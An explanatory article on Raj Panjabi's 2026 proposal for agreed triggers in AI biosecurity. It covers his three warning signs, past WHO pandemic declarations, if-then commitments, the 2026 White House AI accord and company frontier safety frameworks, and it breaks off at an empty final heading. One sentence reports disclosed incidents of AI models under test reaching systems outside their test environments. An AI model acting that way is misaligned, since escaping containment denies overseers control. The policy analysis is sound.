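# Raj Panjabi's call for agreed triggers in AI biosecurity

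## The article, its author and the terms of the debate

On 9 October 2026 the business magazine Fortune published a commentary by Raj Panjabi, a physician who had led biodefense work on President Biden's National Security Council. It concerned AI biosecurity, the effort to keep people from using artificial intelligence to make or spread dangerous biological agents. AI companies already test their models for this risk and block some requests, but in the United States they do so largely by choice. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, argued that such voluntary safeguards, which no law requires and no outside penalty enforces, are not enough. He wants people to agree now on which observable events would show that the danger has grown, and on what response each event should trigger.

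Panjabi is watching for three triggers. In the first, someone without advanced biological training uses AI to get past experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgment. In the second, someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern (a genetic sequence that screening rules flag because it could contribute to serious harm) from a company that makes DNA, or runs one through an automated laboratory. In the third, AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous biological work. He deliberately left out a chatbot answering a dangerous question, the event that tends to make the news.

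### The argument in outline

Panjabi opens with a bird flu alert in 2023, when he advised against briefing the president immediately because his team had already agreed on what would count as an emergency. He then turns to news from the preceding weeks. President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies had signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Bill Gates had warned that AI crossed several thresholds in 2026, including bio-attack capability. The AI company Anthropic had disclosed five cases of biological misuse of its models, and its chief executive had asked the UN Security Council to back a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

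Panjabi agrees with Gates that a line has been crossed, but complains that "nothing followed" because no one had decided beforehand what crossing it should set off. He also thinks most readers take the wrong lesson from a disclosure like Anthropic's. Some conclude that AI has made biological weapons frighteningly easy to get, and others that the safeguards worked and all is well. Panjabi would rather ask what the AI could and could not help that particular user do.

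Panjabi pairs each warning sign with an action. To catch non-experts getting expert-level help, he wants independent evaluators to test models before release, so that the public doesn't have to rely on what companies choose to disclose. For AI-generated sequences, he wants watermarking and tracing tools in biological design systems to help investigators work out where a sequence came from. Because AI may reduce the need for hands-on experience, he also wants more screening where digital files become physical material: at DNA synthesis providers, cloud laboratories (automated laboratories that run experiments ordered remotely) and benchtop synthesizers (machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA). He noted that a bipartisan Senate bill on screening had not moved since January.

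Two of the article's dates need correcting. Panjabi wrote that the signing took place "on Tuesday" and that Anthropic's chief executive addressed the Security Council "last week". A reader on Friday 9 October would take these to mean 6 October and the week of 28 September, but the signing took place on 29 September and the Council met on 23 September. Both phrases would have been correct in a draft written on 30 September or in the first days of October, so the piece probably sat for a week and no one updated it. The correction does not undermine Panjabi's argument.

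### Panjabi's career and interests

Panjabi, the "top biosecurity official" of the headline, was Senior Director for Global Health Security and Biodefense on the National Security Council, which advises the president on security and coordinates the agencies responsible for it. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Former Head of White House Global Health Security and Biodefense* (2023) dates his service in the Biden administration from February 2021 to August 2023. He spent the first year as US malaria coordinator and moved to the Council in February 2022, so he held the biodefense post for about eighteen months.

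The job was partly one of coordination. According to his official biography, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *The Honorable Raj Panjabi*, he played a lead role in carrying out the 2022 national plans for biodefense and pandemic preparedness, which involved more than $12 billion a year across 16 federal agencies. He also helped oversee a 2022 executive order that told agencies to support biotechnology, streamline its regulation and expand its markets, partly by using AI. So he has worked on promoting this technology as well as on guarding against it. (Biographies of this kind are generous by nature. The dollar figures give the size of the programmes and say little about what one official contributed.)

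Panjabi worked in community health before he entered government. He grew up in Monrovia, Liberia, until civil war drove his family out and they settled in North Carolina. In *A Fireside Chat with Dr. Raj Panjabi on the National Biodefense Strategy*, an event at the Washington think tank CSIS, the host recalled that he founded Last Mile Health in 2007 and became widely known during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 and 2015. He was chief executive of the organisation, which supports community-based care, for 14 years. He then led the President's Malaria Initiative, an $800 million programme across 30 countries. This experience makes him a strong source on how officials make decisions during a scare, but a less obvious one on what a given AI model can do.

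He also sits on the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, and mentions this in the article when citing its recommendation on watermarking and tracing. The Commission, founded in 2014, is a privately funded group of former senior policymakers, not a government body. It evaluates US biodefense and lobbies for its own recommendations. Panjabi joined as an ex officio member in November 2023, and the Atlantic Council (2026), the think tank that now houses the Commission, announced his appointment as a full commissioner on 4 February 2026. A later dispatch, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026), urged Trump to restore White House capacity on biodefense. This is relevant to Panjabi's proposal because some office would have to carry out the agreed actions.

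Panjabi also has a commercial interest. In August 2024, Flagship Pioneering (2024), a Massachusetts firm that founds and funds biotechnology companies, including Moderna, announced that he would join as a senior partner and lead its Preemptive Health and Medicine Initiative. His duties would include working with policymakers to "drive policy and advocacy initiatives". According to the Atlantic Council, he still held the post in February 2026.

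One company in that initiative, Apriori Bio, works close to the subject of the article. Flagship Pioneering (2022) launched it with $50 million as a "health security company" whose AI platform infers the variants a virus might produce, as a guide to broader protection. In November 2025 Apriori announced a partnership with a Singaporean research agency that would begin with vaccines against H5 influenza (American Pharmaceutical Review, *Apriori Bio and A\*STAR Infectious Diseases Labs Partner*). That group includes H5N1, the virus in Panjabi's opening story and in the misuse case he discusses at length. On 23 September 2026, sixteen days before the article came out, Flagship Pioneering (2026) announced a Department of War contract to advance medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against "evolving biological threats".

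Readers should know about Panjabi's commercial interest, but it does little to settle whether he is right. A firm that develops vaccines and countermeasures does better when governments worry about biological threats, and so does a partner in that firm. But none of the three actions in the article is to buy a countermeasure, and watermarking rules might well burden companies like Apriori, depending on how a regulator drafted them. The initiative may also have shifted its attention. When Flagship Pioneering (2026) appointed the cardiologist Eric Topol as an adviser in March, it described work beginning with chronic conditions such as cancer and heart disease.

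### Accidents, attacks and tools with two uses

Biosecurity, as Panjabi uses the term, means keeping people from deliberately acquiring, making or releasing dangerous biological material. Biosafety concerns accidents and errors. In *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, an August 2026 report from the AI policy research group GovAI, Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman argue that assessments of AI's biological risks have concentrated on attackers and neglected accidents. Laboratory accidents are frequent and usually do less damage than misuse, which is rarer.

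The two overlap considerably in practice. A laboratory that tracks its dangerous material and limits who may handle it is better protected against both thieves and untrained staff. Sudarshan and Hersman also describe a "gray zone" of hobbyists, new entrants and under-resourced laboratories, whose intentions are harmless or unclear but who work at the margins of the usual rules. Some cases fall under both headings. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden White House's response to COVID-19, told the news site Axios that he worries most about "an accidental release from a deliberate program" (*A convergence of biological risks*, 2026).

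Panjabi writes about biosecurity, but at least one of his warning signs would matter even if nobody planned an attack. If AI lets people with little laboratory experience do dangerous work, more of them will make mistakes.

Almost everything in this debate is dual use, meaning it can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological risks, writes in *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* that AI speeds up drug discovery, vaccine development and outbreak detection, but that people could misuse the same tools to design pathogens. In an exercise NTI ran at the Munich Security Conference, a fictional extremist group did this and caused a pandemic that killed 60 million people. The death toll is part of the script and not a forecast, although NTI calls the scenario a plausible near-term risk. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI*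 (2026), published in Issues in Science and Technology three days after Panjabi's article, asks for at least as much attention to how AI can contribute to solutions as to its risks.

Dual use is also a good reason to keep "AI answered a dangerous question" off a list of warning signs. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question, and an alarm triggered by every such answer would mostly flag researchers.

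### Chatbots, design tools and how to measure their help

"AI" here covers two kinds of system. General chatbots learn from text of every sort and reply in ordinary language, so they can explain and troubleshoot for a person with no training. The usual worry is that they increase the number of people who could attempt something dangerous. Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data to predict or propose molecules or sequences. Their output may be of little use to someone who cannot interpret it, so the usual worry is that they extend what skilled people can do.

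Policy proposals often separate them for this reason. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, gives general-purpose models and biological AI tools separate findings and recommendations, and treats DNA screening and laboratory regulation under a further heading. Panjabi's signs divide in a similar way. Help for non-experts mainly concerns chatbots, AI-generated sequences mainly concern design tools, and his screening proposals apply to laboratories and their suppliers. The boundary is not firm, because a general model can operate a specialist tool for its user.

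Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person achieves with AI than with the other resources available to them. Suppose that novices with textbooks and a search engine finish four laboratory tasks out of ten, and that similar novices who also have a chatbot finish five. The uplift is one task in ten, however impressive the chatbot's answers looked. A model can contain a great deal of biological knowledge and still provide little uplift, because novices could have found the same information with a search engine or because their main difficulty is the hands-on laboratory work. Uplift also depends on the user's expertise, so a result for beginners may not apply to graduate students, let alone professionals.

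Red-teaming is a different sort of test, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a system. Panjabi wants independent evaluators to do this before companies deploy their models. Red-teaming can show that a model gives a determined tester expert-level advice, but it can't establish the sign that Panjabi attaches to it, which is that a person without expertise could use the advice to solve an experimental problem. To establish that, evaluators would have to watch people try.

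### From a design to an organism

Most of Panjabi's argument depends on the distinction between a digital design and a physical organism. An AI model can produce a design in a data centre, but a person has to make the organism. That takes synthesized DNA, equipment, a laboratory and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Panjabi judges that "AI has not yet dissolved those barriers."

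He uses this to separate his concern from Gates's. Gates worries most about whether an AI can design a weapon capable of killing millions. Panjabi thinks the next threshold that matters is whether AI can carry a design into the physical world. All three of his signs are meant to show that the barrier between design and the physical world is weakening. He points to the barrier to show where controls could still work, "while that is still possible", rather than to reassure readers.

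If Panjabi is right about the physical barrier, it protects much better against lone novices than against government weapons programmes. A novice lacks nearly everything needed on the physical side, so a design alone is of little help. Russia and North Korea are known to run offensive programmes, according to the Atlantic Council dispatch. Such programmes probably have laboratories and trained staff already, so a better design could make a difference to them without any of Panjabi's three signs appearing.

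## What a trigger is, and how one worked in 2023

Panjabi wants AI biosecurity to adopt the emergency planning practice of setting "a specific observable trigger, paired with a specific action, agreed in advance". A trigger in this sense includes the condition, the action and the prior agreement on both. For example, a river authority has a trigger if it has decided in advance to evacuate a valley when the gauge at the bridge reads six metres, and if someone reads the gauge.

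If any part of a trigger is missing, the authority has something weaker. If residents see the water rising and worry, but no one has settled what should happen next, they have only a warning sign. If an engineer paints a red line at six metres because floods become dangerous at that height, the line resembles a capability threshold, the level of ability at which an AI developer or regulator says the risk changes. The line becomes a trigger only when someone decides in advance that water reaching it means evacuation. Under a general duty of care, a law might require the authority to take reasonable steps to protect residents but let it decide when and how to act, with a court judging the decision afterwards. This duty covers dangers that nobody thought to list, but it gives little help to an official deciding at two in the morning whether to order an evacuation.

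By this standard, Panjabi's three proposals for AI are incomplete. He does not say what should happen to a model that fails its independent tests, or what investigators should do after tracing a sequence. Wider screening of DNA orders would reduce the danger directly, but governments have no reason to wait for a warning sign before starting it.

### The Cambodian alert

Panjabi's model for a trigger is a bird flu alert from February 2023. An 11-year-old girl in Prey Veng province, in southern Cambodia, fell ill on 16 February. She was admitted to the national children's hospital with severe pneumonia on 21 February, tested positive for H5N1 the same day and died on 22 February. On 23 February, Cambodia notified the World Health Organization (WHO), and a laboratory found the virus in her father. These were the country's first human cases since 2014, according to the outbreak notice WHO (2023)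 issued on 26 February.

Two cases in one family were harder to interpret than the familiar single case in a village with sick poultry, because one relative might have infected the other. They also came when H5N1 was spreading widely among wild birds and occasionally into mammals. CDC, the US public health agency, helped investigate, and according to its *Global Influenza Program Success Story*, the reports raised alarm around the world. A senior WHO official, Sylvie Briand, called the global situation "worrying" (UN News' *Avian flu reappears in Cambodia, UN health agency warns* (2023)).

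The White House Situation Room passed the news to Panjabi, whose team happened to be assessing the country's plans for pandemic influenza. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately. If these were the first cases of a pandemic, the government would have to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days.

Panjabi told him to wait. His team had already agreed that the condition to look for was sustained human-to-human transmission, meaning that the virus passes from person to person in a continuing chain. A bird infecting a villager does not meet that condition, and neither does a patient infecting one relative who infects nobody else. The team worked with health officials to get surveillance data from nearby emergency rooms and compared it with data from earlier years. If people were infecting each other in any numbers, the emergency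 rooms should have seen more sick people than usual. The figures were no higher than expected. Panjabi advised that the President did not need to know yet and promised to report back if the facts changed.

WHO came to the same view by a different route. Investigators identified twelve close contacts of the girl, four of them with symptoms, and tested them all. Only the father was positive. The virus's genetic sequence resembled those of viruses that had circulated in the region's poultry since 2014. WHO judged sustained spread between people unlikely and rated the risk to the general population as low. A month later a joint assessment by the UN's food and health agencies and the world animal health body, FAO/WHO/WOAH (2023), found that father and daughter had both been near sick and dead backyard poultry and that no further cases had come to light. It also gave the same day for the start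 of both illnesses, which suggests a shared source, since a father who caught the virus from his daughter would normally fall ill some days after her. (This last piece of evidence is shakier than it looks. WHO's February notice describes the father as having no symptoms at all.)

Panjabi cites emergency-room figures, which the WHO notice does not mention, and omits the tests on contacts that the notice reports. The accounts are compatible because the two methods detect different things. Testing contacts is a good way to find out whether a known patient has infected anyone. Emergency-room figures might reveal an untraced chain of infection, but a handful of extra patients would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation between years. The tests on the twelve contacts were probably better evidence of whether the girl had started an outbreak.

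WHO's notice therefore supports Panjabi's reading of the outbreak, but it can't confirm what his team had agreed beforehand. The evidence for that is his own recollection, published more than three years later in an article in favor of triggers.

The advice turned out to be right. WHO (2024) later reported six human cases and four deaths across three Cambodian provinces in 2023, and no pandemic followed. But this is modest evidence for the method, because almost any rule that required more than two cases in one household would have given the same answer. The condition was also never met, so the episode illustrates only how a trigger holds people back. Whether the same agreement would have released billions of dollars within days was not tested.

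### Why a trigger might prevent two opposite mistakes

Panjabi says his trigger kept his team both from dismissing a real emergency and from escalating a false one. This seems too convenient, since a more sensitive alarm usually gives more false alarms. The following arithmetic shows how far the claim holds, using only invented figures that are not estimates for Cambodia or AI.

Suppose a full response costs $5 billion and would avert $1 trillion of losses in a real pandemic. If the probability of a pandemic is *p*, responding averts *p* × $1 trillion on average. That exceeds the cost when *p* is greater than 5/1,000, or 0.5%. Officials who care only about average losses should therefore respond above that threshold, even if a pandemic is unlikely.

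Suppose an alert arrives, and experience suggests that only one in a thousand alerts of this kind is the start of a pandemic. The starting probability, or prior, is 0.1%, below the threshold. Under Bayes' theorem, new evidence multiplies the prior odds, here 1 to 999, by how much more likely that evidence would be in a real pandemic than in a false alarm. Evidence twice as likely in a real pandemic raises the odds to 2 to 999, or about 0.2%. Evidence 100 times as likely raises them to 100 to 999, or about 9%.

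| How much likelier the evidence is in a real pandemic | Probability of a pandemic | Average loss averted by acting | Decision at a cost of $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | 0.1% | $1 billion | Wait |
| 2 times | 0.2% | $2 billion | Wait |
| 5 times | 0.5% | $5 billion | About even |
| 100 times | 9% | $91 billion | Act |

A dead child and an infected father are frightening, but they may be weak evidence of a pandemic. If such pairs sometimes occur in families with infected poultry when there is no pandemic, they might be only twice as likely when there is one. Officials who launched the full response to a hundred alerts of that strength would spend $500 billion to avert about $200 billion in losses. Strong evidence can also seem inconclusive, because an alert with a 9% chance of being real is still much more likely to be false, but officials who wait until a pandemic seems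 probable will act too late.

So a trigger can serve both purposes if its condition is much more likely to be met in a real pandemic than in a false alarm. In this example, it has to be at least five times as likely, and ideally far more. A badly chosen condition doesn't give this protection, even if everyone agreed to it early.

If officials agree on a trigger during a calm period, they can argue about costs and probabilities once, before anyone knows which answer will be convenient. They could instead make this calculation when an alert comes in, but the inputs are matters of opinion, and people who are frightened, or who dread the cost of acting, will tend to choose inputs that suit them.

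A strict condition can also reduce the benefit of acting. Sustained transmission is excellent evidence of a pandemic, but by the time anyone can confirm it, the virus may have reached several countries. Suppose a response at that stage would avert only $200 billion of the original $1 trillion. Acting would still clearly be worthwhile, but an earlier response could have averted the other $800 billion. Whoever designs a trigger has to trade certainty against time, and Panjabi's 2023 condition requires a high degree of certainty.

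### The 2009 pandemic, when WHO measured spread

WHO had something close to a formal trigger when a new H1N1 influenza virus appeared in April 2009. Its pandemic plan had numbered phases. The highest, Phase 6, in practice required sustained spread in at least two regions of the world, regardless of how sick the virus made people. Some governments had signed advance-purchase agreements with vaccine makers that took effect when WHO declared Phase 6.

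By 9 June, 73 countries had reported 26,563 confirmed cases. Two days later WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, declared Phase 6 on the unanimous advice of an expert committee. She said in the same announcement that the pandemic would probably be of moderate severity, at least in its early days, and that most patients were recovering fully from mild symptoms, often without treatment. Her colleague Keiji Fukuda had already been telling journalists that Phase 6 would mean wider spread, not sicker patients.

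Few people understood it that way. Planners had spent a decade preparing for H5N1, which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. H1N1 spread easily but was rarely fatal. One WHO web page had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". When WHO changed some of its pages without notice to match its official definition, it looked as though it had loosened the definition. Critics accused it of rushing to Phase 6 to enrich vaccine manufacturers.

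In WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the outside experts who investigated found no evidence of commercial influence. They concluded that WHO had, if anything, waited until community spread in several regions was undeniable. But they criticized WHO for lacking a consistent measure of severity and for having a plan with more phases than distinct responses.

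The action also had problems. According to *The Public Health Response to 2009 H1N1*, contracts obliged some manufacturers to switch to pandemic vaccine, but most governments had not signed one. The first doses took about five months to arrive. By the time supplies were plentiful, the public in some countries had lost interest, and tests had shown that most people needed one dose rather than the expected two. Some governments were left with unused vaccine while many populations had little or none.

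WHO did not include severity in the condition. The investigators advised against including it, and I think the dates support their advice.

Severity remained uncertain through the middle of 2009, so governments that waited for reliable figures would have missed the deadline for ordering vaccine. Early evidence was alarming. In a study of Mexican hospitals, 58 of 899 patients became critically ill, and 41% of those 58 died. The investigators recommended that WHO keep spread as the definition, assess severity separately using indicators such as hospital admissions and deaths, and let the response vary with both.

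In the worked example's terms, Phase 6 was strong evidence about the probability of a pandemic but almost no evidence about the size of the loss. If a pandemic would do only $4 billion of damage, a $5 billion response costs more than it could save, even when the pandemic is certain. People who draft triggers will often have to choose between what they can measure in time and what they fear. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) raised the same problem with red lines for AI, saying that the more precisely someone defines a line, the less closely it matches the real risk.

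### The late Ebola declaration of 2014

Five years later WHO made the opposite mistake. The action was set in advance, but the condition for taking it was left largely to judgment. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind all WHO member states, the director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" on the advice of an expert committee. The declaration brings formal recommendations and, usually, money and attention, but no fixed number of cases or countries obliges the director-general to make it.

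Chan declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa on 8 August 2014, almost five months after the outbreak had taken hold (Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response*, 2015). Nearly 1,000 people had already died (Associated Press' *Panel calls for change at WHO after slow response to Ebola*). By the following May the death toll had passed 11,000. Ashish Jha, who later became COVID-19 coordinator, served on an independent panel that reviewed the response. He called the delay in sounding the alarm the "most egregious failure" (Harvard Gazette's *An indictment of Ebola response*, 2015).

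The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts appointed by WHO, found that experienced staff and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières had both warned WHO how serious the situation was. But WHO officials worried about challenging governments and about the economic damage a declaration would do to the affected countries. They also remembered being criticized for declaring an emergency over H1N1. The two mistakes Panjabi describes are connected here, because the backlash against one apparent overreaction made officials slower to react to Ebola.

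A numerical condition would have made the decision harder to put off, but one based on case counts would have relied on unreliable data. Families hid cases, some national authorities at first denied the extent of the outbreak, and agencies used conflicting definitions of a case. Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's Ebola response, could not say whether an earlier declaration would have made a difference.

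The panel also blamed the all-or-nothing nature of the declaration and recommended an intermediate level of alert. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) objected that Chan already had a milder option, which was to convene the expert committee without making a declaration, as she had done nine times over MERS, another viral disease. On either view, there was a case for taking a milder step early.

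The arithmetic also supports this. If sending investigators costs $50 million and would avert $100 billion in losses in a real pandemic (again, invented figures), it is worth doing when the probability of a pandemic is above 0.05%. The alert in the earlier example exceeds that threshold before any further evidence arrives. Panjabi's team took a similar approach in 2023. It checked the emergency-room data after two cases, and reserved the President's time and the billions in spending for sustained transmission. A series of triggers, starting with cheap actions and moving up to expensive ones, is probably a better model for AI than a single alarm.

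### If-then commitments

People in AI policy were calling this kind of arrangement an "if-then commitment" well before Panjabi's article. Holden Karnofsky (2024) described the general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model turns out to have a specified dangerous ability, its developer must already have specified protections working, and will hold the model back until they are.

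Karnofsky's main example concerned chemical and biological weapons. The "if" was a tripwire capability, the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggested that a substantial chance might mean more than 10%, and that the person might have a college education and some time and money, but no deep expertise. The "then" required the developer to offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and to store it so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could not meet both requirements should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

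Karnofsky acknowledged that no one could run the ideal test, asking novices to make a real weapon. Evaluators would have to use substitutes, from laboratory exercises with harmless materials down to written questions. A model that fails an easier test, such as basic biology questions, is unlikely to replace an expert, but one that passes may still be far from the tripwire. He therefore described leaving a buffer, so that safeguards take effect when tests suggest the capability is near.

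He also thought the form could win support from people who disagreed about the danger. Someone who expects the capability within a year gets safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive commits to little more than some testing. Panjabi's proposal appeals to both groups for the same reasons.

Karnofsky popularised the idea but did not originate it alone. He credited the term to another paper, and had worked on the underlying approach in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic published the first company policy of this type that September. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) also urged companies to make "if-then" commitments, in a version that the journal *Science* published four months before Karnofsky's primer. It called on governments to go further, with policies that take effect automatically when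 AI reaches certain milestones. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He later joined Anthropic.

An if-then commitment turns a capability threshold into a trigger by tying an action to it. Usually, a developer tests its own model and restricts it if it crosses the threshold. Panjabi's triggers would also include events outside the company, such as an order for a dangerous AI-designed sequence, which a developer could miss or have reasons not to look for. Governments, DNA suppliers and laboratories would take several of the actions he proposes.

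In February 2026 Anthropic replaced some of its firm commitments with public goals, partly because its preset capability levels had proved much more ambiguous than it expected (Anthropic 2026). Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought. Anthropic gave biology as an example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

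## What companies and governments have already agreed to do

The newest of the voluntary safeguards that Panjabi found wanting was ten days old when his article came out. President Trump signed the accord on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. ("Super intelligence", in the accord's name, is simply Trump's new term for AI. He ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day.)

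### The accord

The document runs to two pages including the signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and it applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The longest quotations from it appear in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Each company is to set up four layers of control:

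1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that problems get fixed.

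The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

The accord mentions biosecurity once, in its first layer, as one of several "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" that companies should monitor. Its wording on hacking is stronger: companies must ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which an auditor could check. For biology, companies only have to monitor, and they decide what to look for and how to respond if they find it. The difference probably reflects recent disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta of incidents in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments.

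The closest the accord comes to a trigger is its instruction that companies fix the problems they find. But each company decides what counts as a problem and when it has been fixed. The accord sets no deadline or penalty, and it gives no outside body the power to stop a release. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no one announced an enforcement mechanism at the White House either. Trump called the accord "morally binding". When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

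The third layer resembles the independent testing that Panjabi wants, but it is looser. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) pointed out that the pact names no auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that it also doesn't define who may do the assessing, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope that leaves out the main risks, and publish a favourable report. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she gains if the standards favour accredited assessors. But the gap she describes is real, and it is large for biology because an auditor could truthfully confirm that a company's monitoring works as designed without checking whether the model is dangerous.

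Some of the signatories have promised more than the accord requires. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, made commitments much closer to a trigger. Each would define thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The accord has no such clause, but it does add the board committee and the president's signature, which may matter if a signatory later embarrasses him.

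People at the signing disagreed about its significance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has pressed for slower development, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text states that it may make sense over time to turn the steps into law. Within a week Trump had also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Panjabi's triggers would need some office to act on them, and this force is one candidate.

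### The bill that one senator blocked

Earlier on the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have made some of this compulsory. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Developers of frontier models would have had to write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would have had 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

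Warner asked for unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, so the outcome is little evidence of how many senators would vote for such a bill. At least one Republican, Josh Hawley, had called for mandatory pre-release testing in an op-ed that same day.

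According to Roll Call, Cruz said he shared the concerns about the danger, but thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state AI laws, and warned against legislating hastily in a race with China. He said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risk with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

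That effort was also in trouble. On the morning of the signing, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. Two weeks earlier, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In mid-September, a Republican proposal had failed in the same way as Warner's, when John Kennedy sought unanimous consent for his AI Emergency Button Act, the "kill switch" bill covered in The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

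Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor of Warner's bill, told reporters that day that if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the election, the Senate should come back to Washington and "deal with it". His remark illustrates Panjabi's complaint. It is at best part of a trigger, because its condition is vague and would be met only after the harm was done, and senators would have to work out the action once they got back.

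### Biological thresholds in company policies

The conditions that mention biological weapons are in the companies' own policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that names capability thresholds and ties safeguards to them. These frameworks are the closest existing match to what Panjabi asks for.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could significantly help more capable groups, such as a team with expert backing and moderate resources, develop a novel weapon that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

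When a model reaches the lower threshold, Anthropic has to protect it in two ways. It has to make the model hard to misuse, mainly with classifiers, separate systems that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. It also has to guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the classifiers. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and they keep the board informed.

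The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar pair of thresholds. A model has "High" biological capability if it gives novices with some relevant background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may not release such a model until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model becomes "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or could carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help. At that level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board can overrule their decision.

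The OpenAI policy measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. Suppose novices could finish four steps out of ten with those tools, five with last year's best model and six with a new one. Compared with last year's model, the new one adds only one step, and the next may add only one more. A company that always compared its model with whatever was already on the market could keep releasing slightly better ones without ever recording a large uplift, even though novices had become much more capable. Against the fixed 2021 baseline, the new model's uplift is two steps, and later gains would add to that total. The drawback is that this total doesn't measure how much a particular release changes the danger, which is what the decision to release it should depend on.

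The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases its threshold on expected harm. A model reaches the threshold if, in scenarios Google has worked out beforehand, it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to produce additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google tests for an earlier alert level so that it has time to prepare. When a model reaches the threshold, the developers must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must approve the case before general release. A condition based on expected harm is closer to what people fear than one based on a user's qualifications, but it depends on more guesses (how many people would try, and how often they would succeed), so an outsider would find it harder to dispute Google's estimate.

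### Whether "nothing followed"

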